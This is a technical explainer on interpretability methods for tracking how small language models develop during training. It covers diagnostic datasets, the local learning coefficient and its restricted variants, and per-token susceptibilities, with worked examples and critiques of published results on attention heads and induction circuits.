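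Researchers can respond to saturation by writing harder items or by changing the statistic. Reblitz-Richardson changed the statistic, measuring how much random noise could be added to the activations before the linear probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, accuracy was flat, but this noise tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Most of this apparent change came from the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and checkpoints, because the same noise does more damage to small activations. With each layer rescaled to a common size, tolerance hardly changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

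The rescaled measure did show a difference in another experiment, which trained an early checkpoint further on each of three texts. Accuracy ended between 74% and 75% for all three models, but the representations were least robust to noise in the model trained on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Rescaling removed about two thirds of the difference between that model and the one trained on stories, and the rest was only just distinguishable from zero.

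### Finding only what someone thought of

The main objection to diagnostic datasets is that they detect only the skills their designers thought to test. If a model acquires a skill outside a set of 91 tasks, all 91 curves may stay flat. POLCA does not require researchers to specify skills in advance.

Arguably, only a diagnostic dataset shows which skill has changed between checkpoints. For example, if a model suddenly gets better at predicting the second copy of a repeated random sequence, it has learned to use the first copy, because there is hardly any other way to predict the second.

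A diagnostic dataset shows that a model has a particular skill only when its items exclude other explanations for the score. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 66.7% on country area after 5 billion tokens, but the dataset name "knowledge of country sizes" would have misdescribed this early score. Chan and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the results with frequency and position, but they had to think of those features first. They also tried many others, including population and economic output, before they settled on three.

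A well-designed dataset can at least show that its list of explanations for a model's answers is incomplete. When asked which of two universities was founded more recently, the 32B model at 1 trillion tokens chose the same university in both orders for 65% of pairs. These choices were right for 34.6% of all pairs and wrong for 30.4%, so the model had a stable preference for certain universities that had little to do with their founding dates. The preference might reflect how often each name occurs, or something nobody has tested.

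Olsson and colleagues combined the two approaches. The bump in the loss was visible without any diagnostic dataset. They compared the losses on individual tokens before and after the bump and found that most of the changes involved repeated text. They also tested this pattern on random sequences, where the model could not rely on grammar or meaning.

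## What does a learning coefficient measure when the data are restricted?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) roughly counts the directions in weight space that affect the loss on a probe set, so one checkpoint can have a different LLC for each kind of text. An LLC restricted in this way is harder to interpret than a loss, because rare skills affect the exact coefficient and its estimate differently, and because a checkpoint trained on a broad mixture may not be at a minimum of the loss on one part of that mixture.

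### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose that a checkpoint *w*ₜ is at a minimum of the loss *L*(*w*, *q*), so that no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss on the probe distribution *q*. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the number λ for which

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ

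when ε is small, where *c* is a constant. (For some losses the volume has an extra factor, a power of −log ε, which does not change λ.) Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights that are twice as close to the minimum loss.

If the loss is *u*², where *u* is a single weight, the settings within the tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. For a loss of *v*⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4, because this loss is flatter at the bottom and more settings fall within the tolerance. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to the LLC. A loss of 100*u*² is steeper than *u*² and has a smaller *c*, but its LLC is still 1/2.

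If a model has *d* weights and its loss is quadratic in every direction, its LLC is *d*/2. For the 3-million-parameter model of Hoogland and colleagues, that would be about 1.7 million, but the changes in their LLC estimates over all five stages add up to only about 58. One reason is that a neural network's weights can change in many directions without changing its predictions. Another is that, with this estimation method, directions with a weak effect add little to the estimate.

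### From a volume to an estimate

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, but there is a way around this. Suppose we draw weights at random so that a setting whose loss is *h* above the minimum has a relative probability of exp(−*n*β*h*), where *n*β is a positive number. Since *V* grows as *h*^λ, the volume at height *h* is proportional to *h*^(λ−1). The average height of the sampled weights is then

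∫ *h* · *h*^(λ−1) · e^(−*n*β*h*) d*h* / ∫ *h*^(λ−1) · e^(−*n*β*h*) d*h* = λ / (*n*β).

Multiplying the average rise in loss by *n*β therefore gives λ. The estimator of Lau and colleagues has this form:

λ̂ = *n*β · (average of *L*ₙ(*w*, *q*) over sampled weights *w* − *L*ₙ(*w*ₜ, *q*)).

The sampled weights come from a localized posterior, a probability distribution with density proportional to

exp(−*n*β · *L*ₙ(*w*, *q*) − (γ/2) · ‖*w* − *w*ₜ‖²).

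The symbols have the following meanings:

- *n* is the number of examples in the probe set, which for a language model are stretches of text, and *L*ₙ is the average loss on them.
- β is called the inverse temperature. The higher it is, the more the sampled weights keep to settings with a low loss. The theory recommends β = 1/log *n*.
- γ is the localization strength, which penalizes distance from the checkpoint. It replaces the word "nearby" in the definition.

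Apart from the choice of examples, *n* matters only through the product *n*β, and researchers often choose this product directly for language models. Hoogland and colleagues used 23. The recommended β would give about that value for a probe set of 110 examples, but 72,000 for a million examples. For a large probe set, their sampled weights can therefore have a much higher loss than the recommended β would allow.

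Dividing by the product also converts differences in LLC into nats. The estimate rose by 8.62 during the stage when induction heads formed, so the random changes to the weights raised the loss by about 0.37 nats (8.62/23) more at the end of that stage than at its start.

To draw the weights, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

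*w* ← *w* − (δ/2) · [*n*β · ∇*L*(*w*, *q*) + γ · (*w* − *w*ₜ)] + noise,

where δ is the step size and also the variance of the noise. The gradient ∇*L* comes from a small batch of the probe set. It pushes the weights towards a lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore. The average loss along the way goes into the estimator.

### Restricting the weights and the data

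Wang and colleagues introduced two restricted versions of the LLC in their work on attention heads. In the weight-refined LLC, the sampler changes only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds all the others at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC, also called data-restricted, replaces the pretraining mixture with another distribution *q*′. Combining the two can show, for example, how close one head's weights must stay to their checkpoint values to keep the model's current loss on code.

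The calculation uses *q*′, here a distribution of code, for both the gradients that steer the sampler and the loss that goes into the average. The sampled weights may therefore predict prose very badly, since nothing in the calculation penalizes that. If a researcher instead let the sampler follow the pretraining mixture and then averaged the loss on code, the result would measure how much performance on code varies among weights that suit the mixture, which is not the learning coefficient of either distribution.

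### Do the coefficients of separate skills add up?

Here is an invented example with two weights and two skills. Skill A matters for a fraction *p* of the text and has the loss *u*². Skill B matters for the rest and has the loss *v*⁴. On the whole mixture, the loss is

*p* · *u*² + (1 − *p*) · *v*⁴.

To find the volume below ε, substitute *u* = (ε/*p*)^(1/2) · *x* and *v* = (ε/(1 − *p*))^(1/4) · *y*. The condition becomes *x*² + *y*⁴ < 1, which no longer contains ε or *p*. The volume is the area of that fixed shape multiplied by

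ε^(3/4) · *p*^(−1/2) · (1 − *p*)^(−1/4).

The exponent of ε is 3/4, so the mixture has an LLC of 3/4 for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. The share *p* affects only the constant. On text for skill A alone, the LLC is 1/2, and on text for skill B alone it is 1/4. These add up to the LLC of the mixture because the skills use separate weights.

Now suppose both skills use *u* and have the loss *u*². The mixture's loss is *p* · *u*² + (1 − *p*) · *u*² = *u*², so the learning coefficient is 1/2 for each skill and for the mixture.

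| Loss on skill A's text | Loss on skill B's text | LLC for A | LLC for B | LLC for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | *v*⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| *u*² | *u*² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A restricted coefficient is not a share of the mixture's coefficient. If the LLC is 40 on code and 50 on the mixture, we cannot conclude that the other text accounts for the remaining 10.

A part of the mixture also cannot have a higher exact LLC than the whole if the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss on every part. Because no part's loss can then fall, when the mixture's loss rises by less than ε, the loss on a part with share *p* rises by less than ε/*p*. Every parameter setting within tolerance ε for the mixture is therefore within tolerance ε/*p* for the part, so the part's volume shrinks no faster than the mixture's as ε decreases.

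### Why a rare skill fades from the estimate

The exact LLC in the example counts a skill fully even if it matters for one token in a million. The estimator doesn't. In another invented example, consider one direction *u* that matters for a fraction *p* of the text, so that its contribution to the average loss is *p* · *u*². Along this direction, the localized posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*n*β*p* + γ). The average loss is *p* times this variance, and multiplying by *n*β gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

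*n*β*p* / (2*n*β*p* + γ).

If γ were zero, this would be 1/2 for any *p*. With *n*β = 100 and γ = 10, it depends strongly on *p*:

| Share of the text that depends on the direction | Exact contribution | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 (the skill's own data) | 0.5 | 0.48 |

When *p* is small, the γ term keeps the weights so close to the checkpoint that the loss has little effect on them, and the rise in loss used in the estimate is tiny. If a model acquired a rare skill that raised the exact LLC by 0.5, the estimate on the mixture would rise by only 0.083. On the skill's own data, the estimate would rise by almost the full 0.5. This is the main argument for restricting the data when looking for a transition in a rare skill.

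As a skill's share of the text shrinks, its contribution to the learning coefficient fades more slowly if the loss curves more steeply along its direction. Let κ be the second derivative of the loss along a direction. The direction contributes half its full value of 0.5 when *n*β · κ = γ. Wang and colleagues used *n*β = 30 and γ = 200 for their transformer, so the halfway point is at κ of about 6.7. A direction with κ = 100 on its own text would contribute 0.47 there, but only 0.065 on a mixture in which it matters for 1% of the text. The largest κ they found in this model during training was about 5,000, and such a direction would still contribute 0.44 at a 1% share.

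The estimate also depends on how the model represents a skill. Lau and colleagues prove that the exact LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, but the estimate can change because γ penalizes distance in the actual weights. Replacing *u* with 10*u*′ and sampling *u*′ with the same γ raises the 0.083 in the table to 0.48, although the model can compute exactly the same functions. Growing or shrinking weights could therefore account for some of the change in the estimate over training.

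### When the checkpoint is not at a minimum

Training pushes the average loss on the mixture down, but nothing forces the loss on each part to a minimum. At a minimum of the mixture's loss, the gradients of its parts cancel:

*p* · ∇*L*₁ + (1 − *p*) · ∇*L*₂ = 0.

At a minimum of the mixture's loss, the gradients for two parts of the mixture cancel when weighted by their shares, but neither has to be zero. If the first part makes up 1% of the mixture, its gradient can be 99 times as large as the gradient for the rest. A small change to the weights would then quickly improve the loss on the rare text and slightly worsen it on everything else. The weights are even less likely to be at a minimum of the loss on text from outside the mixture. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually not at a minimum of the mixture's loss either, since training is still lowering it.

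The definition by volume does not apply at such a point, but the estimator still returns a number, which can be negative. Suppose the loss on code is (*u* − 0.1)² and the checkpoint is at *u* = 0, where the loss is only 0.01 nats above its minimum. With *n*β = 100 and γ = 10, the sampler soon moves to the lower loss near *u* = 0.1. The average loss of the sampled weights is about 0.005 nats below the loss at the checkpoint, so the estimate is −0.52. If the checkpoint were at the minimum, the estimate would be 0.48.

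When *n*β is 30, every 0.1 nats by which sampling lowers the loss reduces the estimate by 3. The estimate can still be positive after this reduction, since an estimate of 5 could be 8 minus 3. When a restricted LLC decreases from one checkpoint to the next, the weights may have become able to vary more without raising the loss much on that kind of text, or the checkpoint may have moved away from the minimum for that text. Plotting the loss along the sampler's path can help distinguish these two explanations. If the checkpoint is at a minimum, the loss rises from its starting value and levels off, apart from noise. A dip below the starting value means that nearby weights had a lower loss.

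Lau and colleagues list several remedies for negative estimates, including a smaller step size, fewer steps and a larger γ. All of them make the sampler explore less by keeping it closer to the checkpoint. In the code example, raising γ to 2,000 brings the estimate from −0.52 to −0.13, but the estimate for a checkpoint that really was at the minimum would then be only 0.05. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ can overwhelm the effect of the loss. For troublesome cases, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, with a smaller step size and more steps.

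### Attention heads on code and on the Pile

Wang and colleagues applied both restrictions to the model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. They first estimated a coefficient for each attention head on text from the Pile. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged, and heads with similar curves had similar functions. The second layer has two induction heads and six "multigram" heads, which predict common sequences of tokens, including ones with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Multigram heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorized more sequences.

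The team then repeated the estimates on code from GitHub. They expected induction heads to matter more there, because code often repeats variable names and syntax, and the multigram heads to matter less, because many common English sequences are rare in code. The estimates agreed with both predictions.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the Pile, but on code, head 6 had a clearly higher coefficient than head 7. To find out why, the team replaced each head's output with its average and looked for the tokens whose loss rose most. These tended to be in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters for head 6, and were more often in ordinary language for head 7.

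The curves on code also suggested that head 7 formed several thousand steps before head 6. Wang and colleagues checked this with the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues. They disabled one head at a time, so that any remaining drop in the score had to come from the rest of the model. With head 7 disabled, the score dropped when the code curve for head 6 peaked, and with head 6 disabled, it dropped when the code curve for head 7 peaked. In the intact model, the two developments had appeared as a single drop in the score.

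Wang and colleagues describe a head's restricted coefficient as the amount of information the head holds about the patterns in the chosen data. But if code is part of the mixture and the checkpoint is at a minimum on every part, the exact coefficient cannot be higher on code than on the mixture. The higher coefficients on code therefore mean that either these conditions fail or the increase comes from the estimator, which gives a direction more weight when more of the text depends on it. I think the estimator probably accounts for a large part of the increase. The result would still be useful for showing that predictions of code depend more strongly on the induction heads, but it would not show that the heads store more information about code than about all text together.

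For the model as a whole, the choice of data affected the shape of the curve less. The team tried children's stories, Wikipedia articles, abstracts of scientific papers, several human languages and several programming languages. Except on code, the curves looked much like the Pile curve shifted up or down. On scientific abstracts, the fall in the third stage was larger and lasted longer. The development of induction was clearer on code than on the Pile. A researcher who wants only the coarse stages can therefore probably use almost any natural text for a model like this one. Differences between heads show up better on specialized data.

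### A one-layer model as the source of data

The data for a restricted LLC can come from another model. Wang and colleagues also used the predictions of a one-layer transformer, to study what happens to simple knowledge when a two-layer model learns something more complex. One layer of attention is enough to predict many common three-token sequences, but some longer patterns require heads in two layers to work together.

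Wang and colleagues replaced the actual next token at each position with the one-layer model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. They replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far these probabilities are from those of the model being studied. The resulting coefficient depends on how precisely a head's weights must stay in place for the two models to agree as closely as they do now. It is meant to isolate the patterns that a one-layer model can learn.

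Early in training, each head's coefficient on the one-layer model's predictions was similar to its coefficient on the Pile. Around the third stage, the coefficients on the predictions began to fall relative to those on the Pile. Some of the largest relative falls were in heads that had developed new functions, such as induction. Surprisingly, the multigram heads in the first layer also had some of the largest falls, even though disabling them mainly affected multigrams throughout training.

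The team suspected that these heads were giving up simple sequences in order to support the multigram heads in the second layer. Several other measurements fit this explanation:

- At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, these words were no longer among the predictions that suffered most when the team disabled it. Closing brackets were, and the same was true of a second-layer head that specializes in brackets.
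- The prediction of "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer head.
- The weights showed the second-layer multigram heads drawing more on the output of the first-layer ones during the fourth stage, after drawing less on it during the second.

The best evidence comes from an intervention on artificial sentences with parentheses. Wang and colleagues removed the contribution of the first-layer multigram heads only from the input to the second-layer bracket head. This raised the loss on nested parentheses, and the effect appeared at about the time expected from the coefficients. The effect on unnested parentheses was small by the end of training. They call this cooperation between the layers the multigram circuit.

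The coefficients could also have fallen because the two-layer model came to predict text better than the one-layer model, which made their predictions differ more. The checkpoint may then be further from a minimum of the divergence, which lowers the estimate even if no head has forgotten anything. This could help explain why the relative decrease affected all heads. It does not readily explain why, during the third stage, the coefficients fell for multigram heads in the first layer but rose for heads in the second. The case for the circuit is stronger than the case for any particular interpretation of the curves, because the intervention on nested parentheses does not depend on the LLC.

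### Are the estimates accurate enough?

No one knows the exact LLC of a transformer trained on real text, so no one can check an estimate against it. The best test so far uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, and whose exact learning coefficients have been derived mathematically. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates were close to the exact values. They have not proved that the estimator converges to the LLC for networks in general, but they conjecture that it does under certain conditions on γ, which they leave for later work.

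Wang and colleagues reply that the estimates are probably in the right order even if their values are wrong. The order is enough for many purposes, but rare skills can reverse it. Suppose one head has a single direction that matters for half the text, and another has two directions that each matter for 1% of it. With the settings of the invented example, the estimate is 0.45 for the first head and 0.17 for the second, while the exact coefficients are 0.5 and 1. The order is more reliable for comparing one head at neighbouring checkpoints on the same data than for comparing heads with different specialities.

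The settings of the sampler are another concern, because the successful test used very different ones from the work on transformers:

| Setting | Deep linear networks | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 1 | 200 |
| Steps in each chain | 10,000–50,000 | 200 |
| Steps discarded at the start | 90% | None |

The short chains are less of a problem than the large γ. With a γ of 200 and the step size of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues used, the pull towards the checkpoint removes about 10% of any displacement at each step. The sampler therefore settles within a few dozen steps, and the steps before that have little effect on the average. The large γ, however, makes shallow directions and rare skills contribute less to the estimate.

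Settings can also move a stage boundary. On several datasets, the fall in the third stage ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000, compared with 6,500 to 8,500 in the original analysis. Wang and colleagues think the increase in *n*β from 23 to 30 is a more likely cause than the data. Researchers comparing two probe sets should therefore use the same settings for both and be suspicious of a transition that disappears when γ or *n*β changes moderately.

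As a possible independent check, the team tried another geometric measure, the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. On the Pile, it detected the boundaries after the first and third stages but not the one after the second. On code, it was much noisier and did not respond to most boundaries, which the team considers inconclusive. The findings about code therefore rest on the LLC and on the experiments that disabled heads.

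Results also vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the model with three more seeds, and in some runs the LLC of the whole model did not fall in the third stage. Two of the four runs produced only one induction head, so this architecture does not always develop separate induction heads for code and ordinary language. The curves for each type of head were more consistent, and groupings of heads based on the first run mostly carried over to the others.

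### Does a change in the LLC mean that there was a transition?

A 2026 test on a toy network gives a reason for doubt. The network had to compress many features into two dimensions, and at some settings it underwent a transition in which the effective rank of its weights jumped from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds showed a clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run, as one would hope. But the LLC's total drift over training was about three times as large at a setting with no transition as at the standard setting.

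This is good evidence against treating any large change in the LLC as a transition. It is weaker evidence against the method of Hoogland and colleagues, who place stage boundaries where the slope of the curve is close to zero, not where the total change is large. The setting without a transition also had different data, with less sparse features. Each feature therefore occurred more often, and the estimator gives more weight to directions that matter more often, which could explain some of the extra drift. The test used a tiny network and did not restrict the data, so it provides little evidence about how well a data-refined LLC would have done.

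In another small experiment, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition and modular multiplication together. The test losses showed that it generalized on the two operations at different times, but the LLC on the combined data had only one visible decline. A natural next step would be to estimate the LLC on each operation's data separately, which was not done in this experiment. Loss spikes during training also made all the estimates noisy.

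In reply to a criticism by Skalse, Lau and colleagues agree that the LLC measures complexity for a particular model, so a high LLC does not mean that the task itself is complex. They construct a model with one weight that can represent either a simple function or a random lookup table. The simple function has a coefficient of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16, because of the way the weight controls the output. Wang and colleagues found that the LLC of one small transformer was highest on mathematics abstracts, followed by computer science, physics and economics. For the same reason, this ranking may not hold for another architecture.

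*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, raises two further limitations. Researchers have demonstrated refined LLCs only on toy models, and most of the evidence for the LLC is retrospective, since researchers matched changes in the LLC curve to events they already knew about. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

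The multigram circuit is a partial answer. Wang and colleagues did not know about it in advance. They used the restricted coefficients as clues to where to look and roughly when the change took place, then confirmed part of the hypothesis by intervening on the model. But they did all of this after training had finished. A stronger test would be to choose the probe sets, the sampler settings and a rule for identifying transitions on one run, then apply them unchanged to runs with new seeds before looking at any measure of behaviour.

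## What do susceptibilities show about a shift in the data?

A susceptibility describes how some property of a checkpoint would change if the pretraining mixture contained slightly more code, whereas a learning coefficient restricted to code describes the checkpoint on code alone. The susceptibility uses the mixture as its baseline, so the checkpoint doesn't have to be near a minimum of the loss on code. Its sign can also help to distinguish components that support a prediction from components that oppose it.

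### From a mixture to a covariance

Let *q* be the pretraining mixture and *q*′ a probe distribution, such as code. Baker and colleagues consider the blend

*q*ₕ = (1 − *h*) · *q* + *h* · *q*′,

where *h* is a small share. The loss is an average over text, so the loss on the blend is *L*(*w*) + *h* · Δ*L*(*w*), where *L*(*w*) is the loss on the mixture and Δ*L*(*w*) is the loss on *q*′ minus the loss on *q*.

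Now choose an observable φ(*w*), which can be any number that depends on the weights, and average it over the localized posterior, the distribution over weights near the checkpoint. Shifting the data multiplies the posterior density by a factor of exp(−*n*β · *h* · Δ*L*(*w*)), apart from normalization. For small *h*, this factor is approximately

1 − *n*β · *h* · (Δ*L*(*w*) − ⟨Δ*L*⟩),

where ⟨ ⟩ means an average over the unshifted posterior, and subtracting ⟨Δ*L*⟩ keeps the total probability at one. Multiplying by φ and averaging gives the change in the observable:

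−*n*β · *h* · ⟨φ · (Δ*L* − ⟨Δ*L*⟩)⟩ = −*n*β · *h* · Cov(φ, Δ*L*).

The susceptibility χ is this change per unit of *h*, divided by *n*β:

χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*).

Because the formula involves only the unshifted posterior, a researcher can sample weights near the checkpoint once, record φ and the losses on many probe texts for each sample, and calculate all the covariances without training on any of the texts. A positive χ means that φ would rise, on average, if the data shifted towards *q*′. This applies only to weights near the checkpoint, and training on code for thousands of steps could move the model far from them.

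The size of χ depends on how much *q*′ differs from the mixture, and χ is zero if they are the same. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against comparing magnitudes across datasets. For their estimates, they replaced *q*′ with a blend of 10% probe text and 90% mixture. Because the loss is linear in the share of probe text, this divides every susceptibility by ten and otherwise affects only the noise.

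The observable is the rise in the mixture's loss when only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, vary. Its average is that component's weight-refined learning coefficient divided by *n*β, so the susceptibility is closely related to how quickly the coefficient changes as the data shift.

### Single tokens and the response matrix

The shift can also be towards a single token *y* in a context *x*. If ℓₓᵧ is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

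χₓᵧ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓᵧ − *L*).

Averaging χₓᵧ over text from *q*′ gives the susceptibility for *q*′, and averaging it over the mixture gives zero. Baker and colleagues found that, across heads and datasets, the averages over *q*′ text agreed well with direct estimates of the susceptibility. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.8, against the 10 expected for a 10% blend.

The results form a response matrix with one row for each probe distribution and one column for each component. With 13 datasets, the matrix can contain at most 13 independent patterns of response, or 12 after centring, however many skills the model has. Using tokens as rows removes this limit, although the number of components still limits how many patterns the matrix can contain.

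Before interpreting the signs, researchers subtract each column's mean:

| Centred susceptibility | Changes to the component that raise the overall loss tend to make the token | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Less probable | The component "expresses" the token |
| Positive | More probable | The component "suppresses" the token |

A head that suppresses a token in this sense might support a different continuation without directly lowering the token's score. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the heads' direct effects on token scores and found no simple relation.

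### A probe that ignores the component

In an invented example, a model has two weights, *u* and *v*. Its loss on the mixture is *u*² + *v*², and the checkpoint is at the minimum, where both weights are zero. Under the localized posterior, *u* and *v* vary independently. The observable is *u*², and *V* is its variance.

| Loss on the probe text | Δ*L* | Susceptibility of *u*² | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
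| 6*u*² | 5*u*² − *v*² | −5*V* | −4*V* |
| *v*² | −*u*² | *V* | 2*V* |
| 7*v*² | 6*v*² − *u*² | *V* | 2*V* |

The last two probes don't depend on *u*, and they give the same value even though one depends on *v* seven times as strongly as the other. That value comes from the mixture, because shifting the data towards text that doesn't depend on *u* leaves less text that constrains *u*, which increases *u*².

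Centring removes the mixture's contribution, which is the same in every row. The remaining 2*V* appears only because the table includes the first probe. Without that probe, the other two values would be zero after centring. Text that doesn't involve *u* therefore provides no specific information about *u*, however much of it is added.

The result depends on *u* and *v* varying independently. If the mixture's loss also contained a term in *u* · *v*, the two weights would be correlated in the posterior, and text whose loss depends only on *v* would also produce a response in *u*².

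It also depends on *u*² being an ordinary observable, with every average taken over the same posterior. The estimator that Baker and colleagues use for components combines two posteriors. It lets only the component's weights vary when averaging φ and the product φ · Δ*L*, but lets all the weights vary when averaging Δ*L* alone. With subscripts for the two cases, the result is

−Cov_component(φ, Δ*L*) + ⟨φ⟩_component · (⟨Δ*L*⟩_all − ⟨Δ*L*⟩_component).

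In the example, this keeps the second probe's value at *V* but makes the third's 4*V*, because the third probe's loss rises much more when *v* also varies. So a probe that ignores a component can still get a distinctive value with this estimator.

Part of the extra term is the product of a positive number that depends on the head and a number that depends on the text, so it adds a similar pattern across text to every column of the matrix. In the experiments, this pattern would look like a response shared by all the heads.

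### Thirteen datasets and an induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the 3-million-parameter model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. They used 13 datasets, most of them subsets of the Pile, including code, patents, court opinions, corporate emails and mathematics problems. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and calculated a susceptibility for every token and head at the end of training.

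They then rescaled each column to mean zero and variance one and applied principal component analysis separately to each layer's eight heads. This method finds the weighted combination of heads that varies most across tokens, then the most variable combination perpendicular to the first, and so on.

| Principal component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main contrast in the text |
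|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeats and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly closing brackets |

The first component has similar weights on all heads. The team interprets it as a sign that the model has learned to divide the token stream into words, because the contrast follows word boundaries.

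The estimator's extra term may be another reason, because it gives a positive value in every head to tokens whose loss rises more than average when all the weights are perturbed. A trained model often predicts word endings and repeats confidently, so perturbing the weights may raise the loss on those tokens most. The first component could then partly measure how sensitive each prediction is to perturbation. However, the reported correlation between susceptibilities and the losses themselves is very low. Recalculating the matrix with only the relevant head's weights varying in every average would show how much the extra term contributes.

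The second component is small but more informative about individual heads. In the second layer, its weights are positive for the two induction heads and negative for the other six. In the first layer, they are positive for the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. The team counts all three as part of the induction circuit. The heads with positive weights tended to express repeated sequences, while the others tended to suppress them.

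The same correspondence appeared in all four training runs, although different heads had these roles in each run. This is unlikely to be chance, since a random division of one layer's eight heads into two non-empty groups would match the known division only 1 time in 127. However, earlier experiments had already identified the heads, so this is a successful check against a known circuit but not yet a discovery.

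The team also looked for confirmation in another analysis of the same model, which used susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints instead of to single tokens at the last one. The first three components explained 85.8%, 10.8% and 1.6% of the variance. The second layer's six multigram heads stood out in the second component, and its induction heads stood out in the third. The groups therefore remain separate when the probe data changes, but the same circuit can appear in a differently numbered component.

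### Large responses can cancel

A dataset may have a small susceptibility even if many of its tokens have large ones. For one first-layer head, Baker and colleagues added up the positive and negative values over about 163,000 tokens of code and a similar amount of text from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages:

| Dataset | Sum of positive values | Sum of negative values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
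| GitHub code | 171,561 | −145,342 | 26,219 |
| Common Crawl | 128,026 | −130,095 | −2,069 |

The sums for web text are nearly as large as those for code, but they almost cancel. One would expect this from the definition, since Common Crawl makes up about 18% of the Pile and may resemble the rest of it. The curves for the different heads also stayed close together on this dataset throughout training. Text that resembles the mixture is therefore good for measuring average loss but a poor choice of dataset to shift the mixture toward.

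A head's response to a dataset can also come partly from something as mundane as spaces. One head had an unusually negative susceptibility to code. Its negative values summed to about 60,000 more in magnitude than those of the head in the table, and the space character alone accounted for about 17,000 of the difference. Spaces are more common in the code than in the legal text or the forum discussions, and this head was more sensitive to them. Calling the result a "response to programming" would have hidden this, so the per-token values behind any large entry in the matrix are worth checking.

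A token's susceptibility can also depend on how the token is used. In scientific papers, "to" had positive susceptibilities in one head when it was the English word and negative ones when it was part of a LaTeX command for an arrow. Averaging over all occurrences of "to" in a probe set would mix the two.

Susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the rise in loss from disabling (ablating) a head. The two measurements therefore contain different information, but this also means that ablation, the usual way to test what a head does, cannot easily confirm the susceptibilities of individual tokens.

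### Susceptibilities over training

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same model's per-token susceptibilities through training. It represents each of 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each dataset, as a point with 16 coordinates, one for each head. It plots the points using UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two or three and is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

The team compared drawings for steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. Repeated sequences were not visibly separate from word endings at step 9,000, but they were by step 17,500. According to the earlier work, the induction heads form between these two steps.

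The change seen in the drawing also appears in two other measurements. Among repeated-sequence tokens, the share of variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between the two steps. The average susceptibility of these tokens, calculated from about 2 million sampled tokens, rose slowly from around step 2,000, then rapidly from sometime before step 10,000. The change appears later in the drawing than in the averages.

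The team also found a structure it had not been looking for. By step 9,000, a group of spaces, newlines and similar tokens had separated from the rest, and it later formed a projection that the team calls the "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and the number of preceding spacing tokens tends to increase towards the fin's edge. The team suggests that the model has learned to count these preceding tokens, but has not identified a mechanism or tested the idea by intervening on the model.

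The choice of text and tokenizer made this structure easier to find. The sample contained about 42,000 spacing tokens, 16% of the total, and some followed hundreds of others. The small model's tokenizer often splits a run of spaces into separate tokens. The Pythia tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so with it the same text would provide far fewer examples of counting. A researcher who plotted only the first three principal components would have missed the fin.

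UMAP can create false groups if it considers too few neighbours for each point. The team therefore repeated the plots with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored anything that did not appear in all of them. All four training runs eventually produced a spacing fin, but the spacing tokens first separated from the main body in only two of them, so the final arrangement seems more reliable than how it develops.

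### Why each token is an impure probe

Upweighting "However" after a full stop would reward several patterns at once, such as starting a sentence with a capital letter and using an adverb to contrast two ideas. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Towards Spectroscopy* by comparing tokens to light that contains several frequencies, where the overall response combines the responses to each frequency.

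Write the true probabilities *q*(*y* | *x*) as a matrix, with a column for each context and a row for each possible next token. Singular value decomposition expresses this matrix as a sum of modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over continuations. The per-token susceptibility can then be written as

χₓᵧ = Σ *s*ₐᵦ(*x*, *y*) · χₐᵦ − χ̄,

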